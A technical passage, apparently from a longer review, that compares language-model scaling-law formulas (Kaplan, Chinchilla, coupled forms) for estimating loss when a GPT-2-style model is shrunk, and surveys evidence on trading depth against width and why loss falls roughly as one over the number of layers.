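The table gives calculated increases in loss, in nats per token, when N falls and the training text stays the same. The Chinchilla column uses the corrected constants, and the percentages are increases in perplexity.

| Cut | Kaplan formula, L(N) | Chinchilla formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion to 750 million | 0.125 (13%) | 0.085 (9%) |
| 1.5 billion to 150 million | 0.441 (55%) | 0.381 (46%) |
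| 70 billion to 35 billion | 0.093 (10%) | 0.022 (2%) |

Under the Kaplan formula, halving the parameter count N multiplies the entire loss by 2^0.076, an increase of 5.4%. This adds 0.125 nats to the 1.5-billion-parameter model's predicted loss of 2.30 and 0.093 nats to the 70-billion-parameter model's predicted loss of 1.72.

Under the Chinchilla formula, halving N raises the parameter term by 27% (a factor of 2^0.348) and leaves the floor and the data term unchanged. The parameter term is 0.310 nats for the smaller model and 0.081 for the larger. A large model therefore has little reducible loss left, whereas the Kaplan formula treats the unpredictability of language as loss that adding parameters can steadily remove.

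The Kaplan formula's lack of a floor makes its estimate higher than Chinchilla's only for models with more than about 360 million parameters. At about that size, the two formulas predict the same increase in loss from halving the parameter count, and for smaller models the Chinchilla formula predicts a larger increase.

The comparison is a little rough because the teams used different text and different tokenizers. OpenAI's vocabulary had 50,257 tokens and DeepMind's had 32,000. These differences could shift the figures somewhat, but they seem unlikely to produce a fourfold gap at 70 billion parameters.

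Converted from per-word to per-token perplexity, the earlier estimates from GPT-2's published scores are a rise of 12% to 16% for the half-size model and about 53% for a model a tenth the size. These are closer to the Kaplan figures, as one might expect from similar models trained on similar text, but they don't decisively support either formula.

### Formulas in which size and data interact

The Chinchilla formula adds a parameter term and a data term, so it predicts that halving a model's parameter count raises loss by the same amount whether the model trained on 20 tokens per parameter or 2,000. Newer work suggests that the increase does depend on the amount of training data.

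The best public evidence comes from Farseer, a 2025 study by Li, Zheng and colleagues. Its 404 training runs covered 25 model sizes between 100 million and 6.4 billion parameters, and 1 to 512 billion training tokens. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) used these runs to estimate how the benefit of extra parameters changes with the amount of training text. An additive formula implies that this benefit stays the same, but they found that it changed throughout the range. Increasing parameters and training text together usually lowered the loss by more than the combined gains from increasing each separately.

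Farseer's own formula allows for this by letting B and β vary with N, at the price of nine fitted constants. Videau and colleagues, who work at Meta, proposed a simpler one with six:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

If k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. If E is 0 and β is 1, it has the form of OpenAI's joint formula. To compare the three, the team trained 134 models of its own, fitted each formula to part of the results and predicted the rest. The average errors, as percentages of the loss, were:

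| Formula | Within the fitted range | Larger models | More text | Far beyond on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.44 | 5.17 |
| Farseer | 1.66 | 0.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Skaling | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

On the Farseer runs, the new formula also predicted loss best for larger models and more text, but far beyond the fitted range, all three formulas had errors of about 2.4%. Another weakness of the comparison is that it comes from the inventors of the new formula, who say that they had trouble fitting Farseer's and may not have found its best constants. The extra constant also brought no real improvement on the original Chinchilla runs or on Farseer's runs with computer code, where k was between 0.77 and 0.90. However, Busbridge and colleagues had independently used the same form in a 2025 distillation study and noted that it fitted better.

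The coupled formula is therefore currently the best supported option for a developer who can fit it to a set of small training runs. Without such runs, the corrected Chinchilla constants are a sensible default for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

In the GPT-2 example, the choice of formula matters mainly when the model is trained on a lot of text. With constants from Meta's runs, the coupled formula predicts that halving a 1.5-billion-parameter model raises its loss by about 0.10 nats at 20 tokens per parameter and 0.13 at 100. An additive formula fitted to the same runs gives 0.10 in both cases. So a heavily trained model probably loses more from a cut in size than the Chinchilla formula predicts. For a 70-billion-parameter model with Chinchilla's training text, the coupled formula gives about 0.035 nats, higher than the Chinchilla formula's 0.022 but still far below the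 Kaplan figure. This last estimate extrapolates well beyond the sizes Meta tested.

The loss floor, E, is less certain than the total loss. Switching from the additive to the coupled formula lowered the fitted E from 1.75 to 1.14 on Meta's runs and from 0.45 to 0.03 on Farseer's. Videau and colleagues do not interpret these lower estimates as evidence that text is almost perfectly predictable. None of the models came near the floor, so a slow decline towards a low floor fits the data about as well as a faster decline towards a high one.

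Liu and Gore (2026) propose simplifying the formulas in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argue that general features of transformers fix both exponents at one third, and that training text and model design change only the coefficients. They derive the exponent for N from separate terms for width and depth. Their formula fits the Chinchilla and Farseer losses well, and it changes the predicted effect of halving N only slightly, with the parameter term rising by 26% instead of 27%. However, theirs is a position paper, and the exponents Videau and colleagues fitted vary a good deal between datasets.

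### Text used more than once

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained their models on less than one full pass of their data, and they limit their conclusions to that case. A developer with a small dataset has to repeat it, and a repeated token presumably reduces loss by less than a new one.

OpenAI's joint formula covers repeated text because its D is the size of the dataset. Under the formula, cutting the text from 22 billion tokens to 2.2 billion raises the loss of the largest GPT-2 by 0.29 nats and that of a model half its size by 0.23. The smaller model's loss rises less because it overfits less. The formula fits poorly for very small datasets, such as one of about 20 million tokens, where one pass took only 40 updates and overfitting set in very early. Kaplan and colleagues kept dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, at one setting throughout, so better-tuned models might need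 less text.

Muennighoff and colleagues extended the Chinchilla formula to this case in 2023. According to Videau and colleagues, the method replaces the actual token and parameter counts with "effective" ones and keeps the additive form.

Liu and Gore suggest that the number of training steps may be what really limits the loss. They think that once a dataset is large and varied enough, further passes over it could keep lowering the loss. This prediction comes from their theory, and they do not test it with repeated text.

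### A check against other trained models

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained six models for a different purpose and published the final losses in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, so these losses are a useful outside test of the predictions. They also measured two models from OLMo, an open family. The table compares the measured and predicted rises in loss between neighbouring sizes, assuming that the text was the same.

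| From | To | Measured | Kaplan formula | Corrected Chinchilla formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 472M | 285M | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 285M | 144M | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 144M | 78M | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 78M | 37M | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 37M | 14M | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| OLMo 7B | OLMo 1B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

For the six small models, the Chinchilla formula predicts a total rise in loss of 1.11 nats from the largest to the smallest, close to the measured 1.08, even though its constants come from another laboratory's text. The Kaplan formula predicts only 0.77, perhaps partly because it requires sizes without embeddings and the published sizes may include them.

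The Chinchilla formula errs in the other direction for the OLMo pair, where the measured gap is twice the predicted one. Differences in how the two models were trained could explain some of the discrepancy. The interaction between model size and amount of training text could too, since the coupled formula with Meta's constants gives 0.40 nats for this pair if text is unlimited. But under the same assumption, that formula gives a rise of 1.61 nats across the six small models, which is far too large. No published set of constants fits every model family, and an estimate for a new family can easily be off by a factor of two.

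### How an estimate goes wrong

The simplest mistake is to put the wrong parameter count into a formula. The Kaplan formula uses the count without embeddings, and the Chinchilla formula uses the total. A GPT-2 with a tenth of the original's non-embedding parameters and the same proportions has about 184 million parameters in total, nearly 12% of the original's 1,558 million, because the embedding tables shrink more slowly than the layers. The Chinchilla formula predicts a loss increase of 0.34 nats from the total counts, but 0.39 if embeddings are wrongly excluded. This error grows as models get smaller, so measured losses that differ from the prediction mainly for small models are a reason to check the count.

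Extrapolation error is harder to detect, because a formula can fit all the available runs well and still fail outside them. In Meta's comparison, the Chinchilla formula explained over 99% of the variation within the fitted range but missed by 5% far beyond it. On a loss of 2 nats, that is 0.1 nats, more than the predicted increase in loss from halving a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Videau and colleagues found that the errors had one sign where N and D were both very large or both very small, and the opposite sign where one was large and the other small. A developer can look for such errors by leaving the largest and longest runs out of the fit and then predicting their loss. The Kaplan formula has never been supported by such a test at 70 billion parameters, nearly 50 times the size of the largest model used to fit it.

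Training small models poorly makes shrinking look more harmful than it is. A long warm-up has this effect, and so does a learning-rate schedule that doesn't match the length of the run. Hoffmann and colleagues found that planning for over 25% more steps than the run had clearly raised the final loss. If a small model improves noticeably when its learning rate is retuned or its warm-up is shortened, the original comparison was unfair. The shape of the loss curve is a less reliable sign, because a small model's curve may flatten even when the model is trained well. Mircea and colleagues found that progress slowed abruptly in all six of their models after roughly 5,000 to 6,000 steps, and that the smallest models improved least afterward. By their fitted rates, doubling the length of training after that point lowers the loss by 2.4% for the 472M model and 0.9% for the 14M model.

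Training the smaller model on less text has a similar effect on the comparison, which is easy to overlook when a developer keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters constant. The earlier interpolation from *Logarithmic-time Schedules* gave a 19% rise in perplexity, or 0.17 nats, for halving its 1.44-billion-parameter model, but that rise includes the effect of less text. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a rise of 0.18 nats, with 0.09 from halving the parameters and 0.09 from halving the text. Attributing the whole gap to model size would therefore overstate the effect of size by a factor of two.

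A different mix of training text changes the constants. The balance between N and D seems fairly stable. DeepMind repeated its analysis on web text and on computer code and got parameter exponents of 0.50 and 0.53. The level of the loss is much less stable. For the same 1.44-billion-parameter model, the Chinchilla formula predicts 2.44 nats and the measured loss was 2.64, even though the formula was almost exactly right about the effect of halving. When the prediction is off by about the same amount at every size, the text or the tokenizer is the likely reason, and a developer can correct for it by measuring one model and using the formula only for the difference from it. That correction is not enough when the gap changes with size. In the same series, the formula predicts a rise of 0.70 nats from the 1.44-billion-parameter model to the 176M one, but the measured rise was 0.58. A developer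 planning a cut that large would do better to train a few small models on the intended text and fit the constants again.

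## Trading depth against width at a fixed parameter count

A developer who removes layers from GPT-2's design can widen the remaining layers to keep N the same. A six-layer version needs a width of about 4,525 to match the 1.47 billion parameters of the 48-layer original. Formulas that use only parameters and training tokens predict the same loss for both shapes. Experiments that vary the shape at fixed N show that this prediction is nearly right for ordinary proportions but wrong by perhaps a few percent of the loss for a shape this extreme.

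### OpenAI's shape experiments

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues trained models with different numbers of layers and adjusted the width to keep the parameter count, roughly 12ℓm², about the same. They used their formula for L(N) to correct for the small differences that remained. The loss varied by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of the 48-layer GPT-2 shape, although its ratio of width to depth was 715 instead of 33.

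Their formula gives the largest GPT-2 a loss of 2.31 nats per token. A 3% increase in that loss is 0.07 nats, which raises perplexity by 7%. On WikiText-103, a 3% increase in loss would take the same model from a perplexity of 17.5 to about 19.0. By the formula, removing a third of the parameters from a normally shaped model also raises the loss by 3%, so in the worst case the six-layer model performed like a 48-layer design with 1 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. Removing 42 layers and leaving the width at 1,600 would raise the loss much more, by 17% according to the formula, because it would also remove seven eighths of the parameters.

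When Kaplan and colleagues included the embedding tables in the parameter count, loss seemed to depend strongly on the number of layers as well as on size. When they excluded the embeddings, the losses of models with different depths followed a single trend with size, except for models with fewer than two layers or extreme ratios of depth to width.

The embedding tables grow with width, so a shallow, wide model uses more of a fixed parameter count on them. A model with GPT-2's vocabulary, 2 layers and a width of 768 has 54 million parameters, but only 14 million of them are in the layers. A 12-layer model with the same total has a width of about 457 and 30 million parameters in its layers. The Kaplan formula predicts a loss nearly 6% lower for the deeper model because of its extra layer parameters, even if depth has no effect of its own.

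The embedding tables also matter a little for the six-layer GPT-2. At a width of 4,525 they hold 232 million parameters, compared with 82 million in the original. To fit the model into the same memory as the original, a developer would need to reduce the width to about 4,310, which leaves 9% fewer parameters in the layers and raises the predicted loss by a little under 1%.

### How much depth a given width supports

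In 2020, Levine and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect a best depth. They analysed the attention part of each layer and derived a threshold depth that depends on the network's width. Adding layers uses parameters efficiently up to that threshold, but beyond it the network must be wider before more layers regain that advantage. According to the summary of this result in *Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025), the best depth for large models grows with the logarithm of the width.

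Under a logarithmic rule, each doubling of the width justifies the same number of additional layers. If going from a width of 1,000 to 2,000 justifies 10 extra layers, so does going from 2,000 to 4,000. Large models should therefore grow much faster in width than in depth. However, the theory concerns what a network can represent, and training may not find the best function that a given shape allows.

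### Studies with opposite answers

McLeish and colleagues measured the effect of shape by training 22 models on 350 billion tokens each. The models had 50 million to 2 billion parameters, 3 to 80 layers and widths from 256 to 3,072. At the larger sizes, the researchers chose one model with ordinary proportions, one deep model and one wide one. For a given amount of computation, the deeper models had lower loss. The ranking was the same on four collections of web text, although the losses differed.

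Accuracy on standard question-answering tests followed the same pattern. Among the models with about a billion parameters, the one with 36 layers (aspect ratio 36) scored highest, followed by those with 18 layers (100) and 8 layers (320). McLeish and colleagues note that Google's Gemma 2 team similarly found that the deeper of two 9-billion-parameter models did slightly better across its tests. But they also cite work by Tay and colleagues in which shape hardly affected perplexity, although it mattered a good deal for performance after further training on specific tasks.

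A much larger scan of shapes, at much smaller sizes, favours depth even more strongly. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, compared 152 shapes with 0.3 to 50 million parameters that predict text one byte at a time. The best depth rose from 6 layers at the smallest size to 20 at 10 million parameters and 40 at 50 million. With P as the parameter count, their fitted rule is

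best depth ≈ 5.3 × (P / 1 million)^0.46

while the best width grows only as P^0.27. Depth therefore grows faster than width, the reverse of the logarithmic rule.

For a model the size of the largest GPT-2, the formula would give about 150 layers. That model is 30 times larger than any that Sun and colleagues tested, and they do not offer their results as a rule for large models. They matched the number of parameters but not the computation, and did not tune training separately for each depth. Their attention heads (the parallel units into which each layer divides its attention) were only 4 numbers wide, while 64 is typical in larger models.

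Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, reached the opposite conclusion from 30 models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In their most striking comparison, a 64-layer model with 6.38 billion parameters had a loss of 2.417 nats, while a 32-layer model with 6.86 billion had a loss of 2.298, a gap of 0.12 nats. The deeper model's smaller size explains less than 0.01 nats of this gap under either the Kaplan or the corrected Chinchilla formula. One passage instead gives the two models 7.08 and 6.92 billion parameters, but the stated depths and widths match the first pair of figures.

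In *DepthBench*, the best-controlled comparison, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 400 million parameters in seven shapes, from 16 to 70 layers, on 8 billion tokens each. They repeated this for ten designs that differ in how information passes between layers, and chose the best of several learning rates for each design. With the standard design, Pre-LN, loss rose steadily from 2.759 nats at 16 layers to 2.782 at 32. Loss fell over the same range with two newer designs, hyper-connections and full attention residuals.

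The table compares the larger and better-documented pairs. Aspect ratios are in brackets, and the last two columns give the calculated change from the deeper shape to the shallower one.

| Study | Approximate size | Deeper shape, layers × width | Shallower shape | Change in loss, nats | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 1.5B | 48 × 1,600 (33) | 6 × 4,288 (715) | up to +0.07 | up to +7% |
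| Fahim and Karim | 1B | 80 × 1,024 (13) | 24 × 1,792 (75) | −0.16 | −15% |
| Fahim and Karim | 3B | 72 × 1,792 (25) | 40 × 2,432 (61) | −0.16 | −15% |
| Fahim and Karim | 7B | 64 × 2,816 (44) | 32 × 4,096 (128) | −0.12 | −11% |
| Wang and colleagues, Pre-LN | 400M | 32 × 896 (28) | 16 × 1,216 (76) | −0.02 | −2% |
| Wang and colleagues, hyper-connections | 400M | 32 × 896 (28) | 16 × 1,216 (76) | +0.03 | +3% |
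| Wang and colleagues, full attention residuals | 400M | 32 × 896 (28) | 16 × 1,216 (76) | +0.03 | +3% |

Comparing the model shapes directly resolves some of the disagreement. McLeish and colleagues' best billion-parameter model had an aspect ratio of 36, and in DepthBench the best aspect ratios for the standard design and its close variants were between 43 and 76. Most results from models with at least a few hundred million parameters fit a broad optimum of roughly 30 to 100. Within that range, changing the shape probably changes the loss by only a few hundredths of a nat.

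Fahim and Karim's gaps don't fit this pattern. Their 3-billion-parameter pair covers nearly the same aspect ratios as the 400-million-parameter Pre-LN pair, but its gap is seven times as large. DepthBench slightly understates the effect of shape, because its 32-layer model had 9% more parameters in its layers and still did worse. Correcting for that with the Kaplan exponent raises the penalty to about 0.04 nats, still only a quarter of Fahim and Karim's figure. Either the penalty grows quickly with model size or something in their training put the deep models at a disadvantage.

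### Whether extra layers can raise the loss

Fahim and Karim also make a stronger claim, that each width has a critical depth beyond which adding layers makes a model worse, even though it gains parameters. They put this depth at about 15 layers for a width of 512. At that width, their loss fell from 3.945 nats with 2 layers to 3.435 with 16, then rose to 3.468 with 24 before falling to 3.441 with 32.

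A 24-layer transformer can exactly reproduce any 16-layer model of the same width. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so a layer whose output matrices contain only zeros passes the vector through unchanged. If the deeper model has a higher loss on text that it sees only once, either training failed to find a solution that exists or chance affected the result. Fahim and Karim ran each model once, with a single random seed, so they could not measure how much the loss varies between runs. The losses of the 16-layer and 32-layer models differ by only 0.006 nats.

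At a fixed parameter count, a deeper model is also narrower, so it may be unable to imitate a shallower, wider one. If the deeper model performs worse, the cause could be poor training or a real limit of its shape, and only experiments can distinguish the two.

#### Gradients and learning rates

Fahim and Karim attribute the problem to the gradient, the signal that training computes backwards through the layers to adjust each parameter. In their measurements, it weakened exponentially from the last layer to the first, over a number of layers that grew roughly as the width to the power 0.44. The first layers of a deep, narrow model would then learn very little.

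There are several reasons to doubt this explanation. Fahim and Karim measured the gradients after 1,000 steps, only halfway through the learning-rate warm-up. Their optimizer, AdamW, also scales each parameter's change by the recent size of its gradients, so a weak gradient does not necessarily mean slow learning. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found the opposite pattern in Pre-LN models, with the weakest gradients in the last layers. The critical depth also fits Fahim and Karim's own results poorly. The simple formula they suggest, 2.43 times the natural logarithm of the width, gives 19 layers for a width of 2,432, but their best 3-billion-parameter model had that width and 40 layers.

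The learning rate is a more obvious suspect, since Fahim and Karim used a peak of 0.0003 for every model. McLeish and colleagues found that the best rate varied widely between shapes, and that one rule brought their test runs into line:

learning rate = constant ÷ (width × √depth)

Under this rule, models with the same N should have the same learning rate whatever their shape, because N ≈ 12ℓm² and so m√ℓ ≈ √(N/12). DepthBench's results are consistent with this. Within each design, the same rate was best at every shape tested. Using one rate for both 7-billion-parameter models was therefore probably fair, and McLeish and colleagues' rule gives them rates within 3% of each other.

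Using one learning rate for all sizes is harder to defend. The best rate for Pre-LN in DepthBench was 0.002, nearly seven times Fahim and Karim's, although DepthBench's batches were four times as large, which probably explains part of the difference. A rate that is too low can raise the loss as much as a poor choice of depth and width. In a 24-layer DepthBench model with a variant of Pre-LN, lowering the rate from 0.002 to 0.0005 raised the loss by 0.10 nats. If low rates hurt deep models more than shallow ones, they could have produced much of the apparent critical depth at a width of 512. Nobody has repeated the 7-billion-parameter comparison with tuned rates, so the cause of that gap is unknown.

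Adapting training to depth involves more than tuning the learning rate. McLeish and colleagues also started the later layers with smaller output weights, and their deep models did well. Sun and colleagues cite CompleteP, a 2025 method that adjusts both the starting weights and the optimizer for depth and makes deep models more efficient. Researchers still disagree about the right adjustment. McLeish and colleagues cite one group that favors scaling by one over the square root of depth and another that favors one over depth.

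Very wide models have training problems too. When the width was about 256 times the depth or more, McLeish and colleagues saw the loss jump suddenly and not recover. They restarted some of these models with learning rates and starting weights suited to an aspect ratio of 100. The restarted models reached 350 billion tokens, but most of the extreme ones diverged after that. Both six-layer versions of GPT-2 are above this threshold, with aspect ratios of 267 and 754.

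#### The curse of depth

Even a well-trained deep model may get little from its later layers. In the Pre-LN design, which GPT-2 and most later models use, each layer rescales its input vector to a standard size, computes an update from it and adds that to the original vector. This makes deep models easier to train. But the vector tends to grow with each addition, so later updates change it proportionally less. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* attributes the weakness of late layers to this growth and proposes dividing the input to each layer by the square root of the layer's position.

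Wang and colleagues tested how much the later layers matter by skipping one of them and measuring how much the updates from subsequent layers changed. In 32-layer Pre-LN models, only about 1% of layer pairs showed a strong effect, compared with 7% for hyper-connections and 16% for full attention residuals. Swapping two of the later layers changed the loss by more than 15% in about 8% of Pre-LN pairs, compared with 35% and 46% for the two newer designs. Many late layers in the standard Pre-LN design therefore seem to make small, interchangeable corrections.

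Both newer designs change how layers receive earlier results. Hyper-connections carry four vectors per token instead of one, with learned rules for mixing them. Full attention residuals let each layer take a learned weighted average of all previous layers' outputs. Their loss kept falling as the models became deeper and narrower, down to an aspect ratio of 9 with 70 layers. At a fixed total parameter count, a narrower model has smaller embeddings and therefore more parameters in its layers. To control for this, Wang and colleagues ran a second series with about 300 million parameters outside the embeddings at every shape, and loss still improved with depth.

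A deep model can train stably without benefiting from its depth. DeepNorm can train transformers with thousands of layers, but in DepthBench it showed no consistent gain from deeper shapes. Neither did the square-root correction from *The Curse of Depth*, even with a learning rate chosen for it. This is the best evidence that the Pre-LN result reflects the design and not just a badly chosen learning rate, but it isn't conclusive because Wang and colleagues tuned only the learning rate.

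The newer designs also have drawbacks. A version of attention residuals that uses fewer resources by storing sums over blocks of layers did best at 20 layers, and a more stable version of hyper-connections did best at 24. At 1.6 billion parameters, models with full attention residuals still improved with depth, but those with ordinary hyper-connections no longer clearly did. Wang and colleagues suspect that hyper-connections need more careful tuning at that size.

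González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, tested another alternative under the same conditions, a design that keeps a compact memory of earlier layers' outputs alongside the usual vector. It had lower perplexity than Pre-LN at every shape tested. At 400 million parameters it did best with a moderate ratio of depth to width, but at 1.6 billion its perplexity fell steadily as layers increased from 28 to 54. The two papers share two authors, so this is not a fully independent check.

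Making a GPT-2-style model deeper than usual at the same parameter count lowers its loss little or not at all. Being shallow is a bigger disadvantage for newer designs such as hyper-connections. At 400 million parameters, hyper-connections had a loss 0.08 nats below Pre-LN with 32 layers, but only 0.03 nats below with 16.

### Depth and response time

Layers must run one after another, but the multiplications within a layer can run in parallel on thousands of processing units. Two models with the same N do roughly the same amount of arithmetic, but the wide GPT-2 does it in 6 large stages and the original in 48 smaller ones. Modern processors generally handle a few large matrix multiplications more efficiently than many small ones.

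Wang and colleagues measured the operations and time needed to process a 4,096-token prompt on an Nvidia A100 processor. At about 400 million parameters, increasing the depth from 16 to 70 layers raised the operation count from roughly 3.0 to 4.4 trillion. Part of the increase came from the layers holding a larger share of the parameters, and most of the rest came from comparing tokens with one another, which takes work proportional to depth times width. Towards the deepest models, processor time grew more sharply than the operation count.

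During generation, a transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The memory this takes is proportional to the same product, ℓm, which is 76,800 for the 48-layer GPT-2 and 27,150 for the six-layer version. The six-layer version therefore needs 65% less memory for stored keys and values. The saving matters most for long conversations and for servers that handle many users at once.

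Using one-eighth as many layers will probably cut the time to generate each new token by much less than a factor of eight. When a model serves one user, the processor spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, and both versions have the same number of parameters in their layers. The wider model also compares its final vector with a larger table, so the processor fetches about 9% more in total than for the original. Any speedup comes from having fewer layers, because each layer adds a fixed delay that depends on the hardware and software.

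In McLeish and colleagues' training set-up, deeper models reached a given loss with fewer operations, but wider ones often reached it in less processor time. The least efficient shapes, which were deep and very narrow, needed about 50% more operations than the best shapes and over 200% more processor time. The team split the work within each layer across processors but did not assign different layers to different processors, which would probably have helped the deep models.

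### Judging a proposed shape

A developer considering a new shape can work through the following steps.

1. Count the parameters with and without embeddings. The count without them is the one to hold fixed when isolating the effect of shape, and the total is the one that has to fit in memory.

2. Calculate the aspect ratio. Between about 30 and 100, shape hardly matters for a standard design, and the loss formula needs no correction larger than a few hundredths of a nat. Both half-size versions of GPT-2 fall in this range, with ratios of 67 and 33, so they should perform almost equally well.

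3. For a shape outside that range, train small models with the intended number of layers. Six-layer models with 100 and 400 million parameters would have widths of about 1,180 and 2,360. Comparing each with a normally proportioned model of the same N shows whether the gap grows with size. Keeping the final aspect ratio of 754 would not work for such a test, because a 100-million-parameter model would then have only two or three layers.

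4. Try several learning rates for each shape and repeat at least one pair with a different random seed. If the gap shrinks after tuning, some of it came from the training and not from the shape. Very wide models also need a long run, since McLeish and colleagues' instabilities appeared only after 50 billion tokens.

5. Time both shapes on the hardware that will run them, with realistic prompt lengths and numbers of users. For training time, a few steps of each shape are enough.

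The last comparison may justify a larger shallow model. If using six layers raises the loss by 3%, the Kaplan formula implies that N must grow by a factor of 1.48 to compensate, provided the penalty stays the same as the model gets wider. The larger model would have about 2.2 billion parameters and a width of 5,500. It would match the 48-layer GPT-2's loss with an eighth of the layers, but it would need nearly 50% more computation per token, so it is worth building only if it still responds faster when timed.

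## How loss falls as layers are added

A developer who wants GPT-2's design with 24 layers, or with 6, at some other width needs a formula in which depth appears on its own. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, replaced the parameter term of the Chinchilla formula with one term for width and another for depth:

L(m, ℓ, D) = E + a/m^p + b/ℓ^q + c/D^r

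They took the losses that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered from DeepMind's graph and looked up each model's width and depth in the original paper. They dropped the 40 runs with the highest losses, most of them from early in training, which left 203. The fitted exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The average error was 0.4% of the loss and was no larger on runs left out of the fit.

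An exponent of 1 means that doubling the number of layers halves the depth term. The estimate of 1.2 is compatible with an exponent of 1, but also with 0.8 or 1.6. When Liu and colleagues left the first and last layers out of the count, because these behave differently from the rest, the exponent was 1.1 ± 0.2. They also refitted the formula to 200 random resamplings of the runs and got an average exponent of 1.01 with a spread of only 0.02. That spread is hard to reconcile with the ± 0.3 of the main fit, so the wider range is safer to use.

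Two members of the team, Liu and Gore, later fixed the exponents at 1, 1 and 1/3 and fitted only the coefficients, this time to 235 runs:

L = 1.785 + 381/m + 2.98/ℓ + 1,084/D^(1/3)

For the largest GPT-2, with a width of 1,600 and 48 layers, the width term is 0.238 nats and the depth term is 0.062. They add up to 0.30 nats, close to the 0.31 that the corrected Chinchilla formula gives for the parameter term of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

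The width term can be explained by superposition. A model needs to represent far more features of text than its vectors have dimensions, so it gives them overlapping directions. The squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, and the resulting interference adds a loss that also shrinks in proportion to 1/m. The explanation for the depth term depends on what the layers do.

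### Three accounts of what layers do

Liu and colleagues compared three accounts, each with different consequences for a model that gets more layers.

| Account | What one layer does | Effect of adding layers | Loss from limited depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building abstractions | Combines earlier results into more complex ones | Early layers keep their jobs and new layers do new work | Depends on the structure of the data |
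| Following a smooth process | Takes a short step along a smooth path | Steps get shorter, and neighbouring steps point in similar directions | About 1/ℓ³ after full training |
| Averaging | Makes its own noisy estimate of the same change | Steps get shorter, but neighbouring steps are nearly unrelated | About 1/ℓ |

To see which one fits, they ran trained models on about 2 million tokens of web text and recorded each token's vector after every layer. In the 24-layer Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the first and last layers each turned the vector by nearly 90 degrees, while most of the layers between them each turned it by roughly 26 degrees.

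The vectors of 99.6% of tokens changed by similar amounts all the way through the model. The other 0.4% stopped changing early, and those that the team checked were the first tokens of documents. This counts against the idea that layers build successive abstractions, because easy tokens should then need fewer layers and their vectors should stop changing early. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer also turned the vector less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. The extra layers seem to divide the same work, which fits either averaging or a smooth process.

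The angle between one layer's change and the next layer's was large, which favours averaging. On a smooth path, the two changes should point in much the same direction. Qwen2.5 models and Meta's older OPT models gave broadly similar results, although the last few layers in OPT seemed to have a separate function.

### Evidence from skipping layers

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) used much the same layer-skipping test as Wang and colleagues, mostly on Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 80 layers.

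Skipping a layer in the first half changed many of the computations after it. Apart from a few layers at the very top, skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers and almost none on the predictions for later tokens. But it affected the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did. The second half therefore seems to adjust the probabilities of the next token through many small, largely independent corrections. When Csordás and colleagues applied the model's final scoring step to vectors from intermediate layers, the predictions also began to converge on the final ones near the middle.

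They also tested whether a deeper model performs new kinds of computation. They used linear maps to predict the vectors inside a Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion parameters from those inside a separately trained one with 1.5 billion. The best matches were at the same relative depth, so a layer halfway through the small model matched one halfway through the large model. If the large model had used its extra layers for new computations, those layers should have been hard to predict.

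Later layers also contributed no more to questions that required several linked facts than to questions that required few, and no more to difficult mathematics problems than to easy ones. The samples were small, with 20 examples at each level of difficulty and only ten problems in most of the other experiments.

The contrast between the two halves doesn't fit the idea that all middle layers do the same thing. Liu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which layers form groups with different functions and averaging happens within each group. Their example is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model completes with "Seattle". They disrupted the words "The Space Needle" so that the model failed, then restored single vectors from an undisturbed run.

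Restoring a vector for one of those words at any of several earlier layers recovered much of the answer, as did restoring the vector for "downtown" at any of several later layers. Meng and colleagues had earlier found two such groups of layers in the 48-layer GPT-2, and the number of layers in each seems to grow roughly in proportion to a model's depth. The evidence comes from one kind of prompt and excludes five smaller Pythia models, which did not answer correctly.

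Transformers can use depth for more than averaging. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics problems used more layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in a design that reuses the same parameters at every layer. The averaging in large models may therefore result as much from training on general text as from the architecture.

### Why averaging makes loss proportional to 1/ℓ

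Suppose a token's vector needs to change by some ideal amount g, and every layer estimates the whole of g with its own error.

1. Each of the ℓ layers adds 1/ℓ of its estimate. The additions sum to g plus the average of the ℓ errors.
2. Squaring that average gives ℓ squared errors and ℓ(ℓ − 1) products of two different errors, all divided by ℓ².
3. If the errors are independent and average to zero, so do the products. With v as the typical squared error of one layer, the expected total is ℓv/ℓ², or v/ℓ.
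4. Loss is lowest when the vector is exactly right. Near a minimum, a small error raises the loss in proportion to its square, so the loss from limited depth is proportional to v/ℓ.

Increasing the number of layers from 12 to 48 halves the typical error in the vector and quarters the loss that error causes. Both reductions follow from the rule that makes the average of many measurements more accurate than a single measurement.

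Layers that make the same mistake can't cancel it. If the products of different errors average s instead of zero, the expected squared error is

s + (v − s)/ℓ

Adding layers reduces only the second part. A fitted formula would include the shared error s in the floor or the width term.

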